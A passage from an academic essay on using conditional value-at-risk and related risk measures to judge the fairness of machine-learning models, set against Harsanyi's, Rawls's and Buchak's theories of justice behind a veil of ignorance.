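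Walley calls upper previsions coherent if they are consistent with one another. For bounded losses that anyone can add together and scale, this requires three things: the price never exceeds the largest possible loss, it scales with the loss, and the price of a sum is at most the sum of the prices. Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, proved that the prices meeting these conditions are exactly the coherent risk measures. Translation equivariance and monotonicity are missing from the list, but they follow from it. Since a sure loss of c has a price of at most c,

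ρ(L + c) ≤ ρ(L) + c and ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L + c) − c,

so the two sides of each inequality are equal. If L never exceeds M, then L − M is never positive, its price is at most 0, and ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M) + ρ(L − M) ≤ ρ(M).

The definition needs no reference distribution, and it gives a reason to obey the axioms, since a person whose prices are inconsistent enough can lose money for certain. Pelessoni and Vicig show that this can happen to someone who sets prices by value at risk. Suppose there are twenty equally likely outcomes and twenty contracts, each of which costs its holder $1 in a different outcome. The 95% quantile of each loss is 0, so this person would accept any contract for one cent. If they accept all twenty, they receive 20 cents and pay $1 whatever happens. CVaR at α = 0.05 prices each contract at $1.

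This argument is weaker for someone evaluating models, who isn't trading at these prices. Neither the argument nor the axioms determine how large the set should be. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) still find it remarkable that finance and the theory of imprecise probability reached the same axioms from different starting points, and take this as evidence that the axioms are well grounded.

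Fröhlich and Williamson also describe how CVaR differs from Ellsberg's second urn. Law invariance requires a reference distribution, so someone who uses a law-invariant measure must start from one distribution, and then acts as if they doubted it. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated" ambiguity, because the decision maker adds it to a problem with known chances. The cautious patient doesn't believe that the bad results are more likely than her doctor told her, but her CVaR is the same as if she feared they might be. A worst-case distribution can therefore describe someone's attitude without being a forecast.

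### Priority behind a veil of ignorance

The five losses can belong to five possible futures of one person or to five groups of people. Two twentieth-century arguments base a theory of justice on this similarity. In both, someone chooses between societies without knowing who they would be in them.

The economist John Harsanyi (1953) gave this chooser an equal chance of being each person. He argued that a rational chooser maximises expected utility, so the best society is the one with the highest average utility. If prediction loss measured how badly off people are, his rule would rank models by their mean loss. The philosopher John Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assign any probabilities to their future positions. He argued that they would look to the worst position, and his difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Looking to the worst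 position among groups means judging a model by its largest group loss, which is 0.60 in the running example.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's terms, Harsanyi's chooser considers one probability distribution over positions, while Rawls's considers all of them. CVaR at α = 0.4 would suit a chooser who thinks the chance of landing in a group might be up to 2.5 times the group's share of the population. But this doubt is odd, because nobody could collect data on that chance. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts Harsanyi's equal chances as a way of treating people equally rather than as an estimate, and bases her own argument on risk aversion.

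She starts with a choice between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, 50% of 4, 29% of 6 and 1% of 7, which gives an expected utility of 4.01. Described in steps, it guarantees 1 and offers an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of another 1. Buchak lets people weight each step by a function r of its probability. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

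1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10,

so a person with this attitude keeps the dull job. She argues that this is as rational as maximising the average. The person has the right probabilities but cares less about benefits that occur only in the better outcomes.

Replacing probabilities with shares of a population gives rank-weighted utilitarianism. John Weymark introduced the version that favours the worse off in 1981, as the generalized Gini family. It weights each person's utility by their rank, and the weight is never smaller for someone worse off. For five equal groups, r(p) = p² gives weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25 from the best off to the worst off. With these weights, the running example has a value of 0.292. Applied to losses, the generalized Gini rules are the spectral risk measures.

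People differ in how much risk they accept, so Buchak has to say which attitude applies behind the veil. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might risk heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice. In general, she thinks that when we don't know which risks a person would accept, we should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. If everyone behind the veil is this cautious, they agree on a rule that puts extra weight on the worst-off positions.

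She defends the principle by asking what we would owe the person afterwards. Anyone who could have done better under another choice can ask for a justification, and those who end up badly off are owed a stronger one. The better off are still owed something, so she doesn't go as far as Rawls. A policy under which they lose 2,000 units so that the worse off gain 10 would be hard to justify to them. Her view compares what people have with what they could have had, and doesn't treat inequality as bad in itself.

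Buchak's conclusion depends on who counts as the "most cautious reasonable person". Someone who thinks we should be neutral about risk on a stranger's behalf gets Harsanyi's average from the same argument, and someone who thinks we should be maximally cautious gets Rawls's rule. Buchak acknowledges both possibilities and doesn't claim that anyone can say exactly which attitudes to risk are reasonable. Her argument therefore supports giving some priority to the worst off but doesn't determine how much.

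In a 1993 study by Erik Nord that Buchak cites, people who compared distributions of health outcomes weighted the interests of the worst off roughly five times as heavily as those of the best off. They were much less cautious about their own health. Buchak explains the difference by saying that most people accept more risk for themselves than we may impose on strangers. The difference could also mean that people don't derive their views on fairness from their attitude to risk at all.

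### CVaR between Harsanyi and Rawls

CVaR equals Harsanyi's average when α = 1 and the largest group loss when α is at most the worst-off group's share. The table covers values of α in between. Its last two columns give the reduction in another group's loss that would offset an increase of 0.001 in group E's loss.

| Rule | Weights on A, B, C, D, E | Value | Reduction needed for A | Reduction needed for D |
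|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's average | 0.20 each | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Generalized Gini, r(p) = p² | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.292 | 0.009 | 0.0013 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375 | No reduction is enough | 0.001 |
| Largest group loss | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.60 | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |

CVaR gives people in the tail absolute priority over everyone else, as Rawls does for the worst off, but within the tail it weighs everyone's losses equally, as Harsanyi does, so it isn't a gradual compromise between the two. Buchak's view rules out CVaR because she holds that everyone's interests count for something. A weighted average of CVaR and the mean would satisfy her. To match Nord's ratio of five to one between groups E and A, an evaluator could give a weight of 4/9 to CVaR at α = 0.2 and 5/9 to the mean, which yields 0.378.

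*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* keeps Harsanyi's expected utility and builds risk aversion into the utility function. Each person receives a benefit b from the model's decision, and their utility is b raised to a power between 0 and 1, so an extra unit of benefit counts for less the more they already have. The welfare measure is the expected utility of a randomly chosen person. In one example, a model gives five people a benefit of 0.80 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. The first model is better under Rawls's rule because its lowest benefit is higher. The second is better under the welfare measure, and also under the average over the worst-off share α if α is above 0.24.

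The paper uses the measure in training to require a minimum level of welfare. Raising the minimum reduced the models' accuracy but also narrowed the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates.

This approach satisfies the axiom that people whose benefit is the same under two models shouldn't affect which model is better. CVaR violates it. Suppose there are five groups of equal size. Two have losses of 0.50 and 0.10 under the first model and 0.40 and 0.30 under the second, and the other three have no loss under either. At α = 0.4 the CVaRs are 0.30 and 0.35, so the first model is better by CVaR. If one of the other three groups instead has a loss of 0.60 under both models, the CVaRs become 0.55 and 0.50, and the second model is better. Someone who thinks a person's claim depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms will see this reversal as a mistake. Buchak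 accepts that unaffected people can change the ranking, because in her view priority comes from a person's position relative to others.

### Where the analogy breaks down

More data should reduce doubt, so Löhr and colleagues build sets of distributions that shrink as evidence accumulates. Each set contains the distributions that explain the relevant data almost as well as the best-fitting one. Its radius, measured by a form of relative entropy, is log(1/c)/e, where e is the amount of evidence and c is a cut-off for plausibility.

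We can apply the same formula to the share of group E in the running example, with c = 0.1. If 20 of 100 patients belong to the group, its true share could plausibly be from 12% to 29%. If the other groups divide the rest equally, the worst-case expected loss is 0.247. If 2,000 of 10,000 patients belong to the group, the range narrows to between 19% and 21%, and the worst-case expected loss falls to 0.204. CVaR at α = 0.4 is 0.375 for both samples. Löhr and colleagues therefore treat the tail mass and the size of the set as separate choices.

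A fixed α therefore makes sense as a way to express priority for the worst off, an attitude to risk, or uncertainty that today's data can't resolve, such as the hospital's uncertainty about next year's patients. It doesn't make sense as an allowance for sampling error.

Another difference is that one person's possible outcomes can offset each other in a way that different people's outcomes can't. A patient who accepts a small chance of a bad result gets a larger chance of a good one in return. If a model serves group E badly to serve groups A to D well, the members of group E get nothing in return. Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores this distinction between persons. The objection also applies to CVaR, because a benefit to group D can offset harm to group E when both groups are in the tail.

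Buchak replies that her theory does respect the distinction. A person may take more risk than the cautious default with their own prospects, but society may not depart from the default when it trades one person's interests against another's. But Weithman (2025) argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that her equal-chance assumption is untenable and that her rule fails for one of the cases that matter most to her.

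The two kinds of caution also conflict when an evaluator has to apply both. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel asks how to judge a policy when we don't know who will be badly off or which state of the world will occur. The table restates his examples as losses for two people, Cat and Dan, in two equally likely states.

| Policy | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan |
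|---|---|---|
| C | 40, 40 | 10, 50 |
| D | 40, 45 | 0, 40 |
| E | 50, 40 | 10, 40 |

Nebel gives the worse of two results a weight of ¾ and the better one ¼, both between people and between states. For losses, this is the equally weighted average of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.5. One method is to combine the losses of the two people, Cat and Dan, in each state and then combine the states. This gives 40 for policy C and 40.3 for policy D, so C ranks higher. But Cat's own risk is lower under D (30 rather than 32.5), and so is Dan's (43.75 rather than 47.5), so both would rationally choose D.

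The other method first works out each person's risk across the states and then combines the results across people. It gives 40.3 for D and 40 for E, so it ranks E as better. Yet D has the better distribution in both states, with 43.75 against E's 47.5 in the first and 30 against 32.5 in the second. Nebel argues that Buchak's veil leads to a third method, which has both faults.

The order of the two steps matters in model evaluation as well. Li and colleagues first average the loss among people with the same attributes, which removes chance errors, and then look at the tail of those averages. Suppose one model gives two people a loss of 0.5 each, and another gives one of them 0.8 and the other 0, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. Averaging first favours the second model, because each person's expected loss is 0.4 instead of 0.5. An evaluator who applies Nebel's weights to the final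 losses gets 0.5 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, and so prefers the first.

The mean avoids all of these conflicts. Harsanyi made this into an argument for utilitarianism. He argued that if individuals and society all maximise expected utility, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must maximise a sum of individual utilities. Defenders of priority have to reject one of these premises. Many reject the last, and accept that a fair policy can sometimes be worse in expectation for everybody. This is a real drawback, but people who care about how losses are spread may be willing to tolerate it.

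### Prediction error and primary goods

Li and colleagues write that their method "instantiates Rawls' theory of distributive justice" by treating loss as the resource to share out. This claim is too strong, because Rawls was concerned with the institutions of a society and with what he called primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, power, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He also applied the difference principle only after securing basic liberties. The people for whom a model makes the largest errors may be well off in primary goods. For instance, a model that estimates tax bills might do worst on people with many foreign investments.

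An error can benefit the person concerned, as when a lender's model wrongly predicts repayment and someone gets a loan they would otherwise be refused. With losses of 0 and 1, this error counts as much as wrongly refusing a good applicant. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* instead ranks an undeserved favourable decision as the best result for the individual and an undeserved refusal as the worst. For yes-or-no decisions, its method allows any benefit value for each of the four combinations of prediction and truth. Benefits are closer than prediction errors to what theories of justice are about, although an undeserved loan can also ruin the borrower.

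Rawls needed to know only which group is worst off. An evaluator who averages over a tail also has to assume that the losses measure harm on one scale, so that a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 for one person is as bad as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 for another. This assumption is easier to defend for days of avoidable pain than for cross-entropy, the loss in the satellite image experiments.

The best reply is that the argument for priority doesn't depend on Rawls's list of goods. Buchak leaves open what a society is distributing and asks only how to weigh it. When a model is used to decide who gets a diagnosis, a loan or a job interview, its errors directly affect people's health and opportunities, and those who bear the most serious errors have a claim to attention. An evaluator who relies on this reply has to show that a higher value of the chosen loss corresponds to greater harm.

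### What anonymity hides

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* requires law invariance, which it calls symmetry, and Harsanyi's assumption that the evaluator has an equal chance of being anyone has the same effect. This anonymity is valuable because it prevents an evaluator from quietly discounting the losses of a group they care less about. But it leaves out facts that many people consider essential to fairness.

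One of these is who is harmed. Suppose local hospitals used to turn away the people in group E, while the people in group A have always had good care. Many would say that a loss of 0.60 is worse when it falls on group E, because it further wrongs people who have already been wronged, but a law-invariant measure treats the two cases alike.

The measure also doesn't show why a group's loss is high. The group's illness may be hard for anyone to diagnose, or the developer may have collected too little data from the group. Li and colleagues mention that less than 5% of participants in more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute were non-white. Such gaps can affect the evaluation as well as the model, because α is a share of the test data. A group that makes up 20% of patients but 5% of the test data can have an average loss above CVaR at α = 0.1.

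Biased labels can completely hide a harm from a risk measure. Suppose 40% of a group has a disease, but doctors have diagnosed only half of those cases. A model that reproduces the medical records perfectly has a recorded loss of 0 for the group but misses half of its sick members. Every coherent measure of the group's recorded losses is then also 0. Williamson and Menon say that the loss should ideally capture every aspect of the problem except fairness. That condition fails here because the records that define the loss are already unfair.

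Someone also has to choose the loss, the attributes Z and the tail mass α. The choice of loss can change which group counts as worse served. If a model misses 10% of one group's members and falsely flags 12% of another's, the second group is worse served by error rate. But if a missed case counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, the losses are 0.20 and 0.12, and the first group is worse served. In Li and colleagues' method, the modeller makes these choices, and the people the model affects need not have any say.

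A mean loss shares all of these problems with CVaR. It uses the same biased labels, requires the same choice of loss, and sets α to 1 without anyone having to defend that value. Although the formula is anonymous, an evaluator can still look at who is in the worst subpopulation and ask why. If the reason is a history of discrimination, the evaluator can give up law invariance and put extra weight on a named group.

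Li and colleagues add that worst-subpopulation performance has a clear meaning that evaluators can explain to people outside the field. Others can contest choices that an evaluator has written down more easily than a trade-off that nobody has stated. For example, a patients' organisation can object that an α of 20% overlooks people with a rare condition, or that Z leaves out language.

That reply is persuasive only if the evaluator publishes the choices and, preferably, makes them before seeing the results. The running example looks better than a model that gives everyone a loss of 0.25 when α is above about 0.73, and worse when α is lower, so its developer could pick a flattering value. Publishing CVaR for every α would prevent this. Biased labels are a harder problem, because critics would need a second source of evidence, such as a fresh examination of a sample of the patients.
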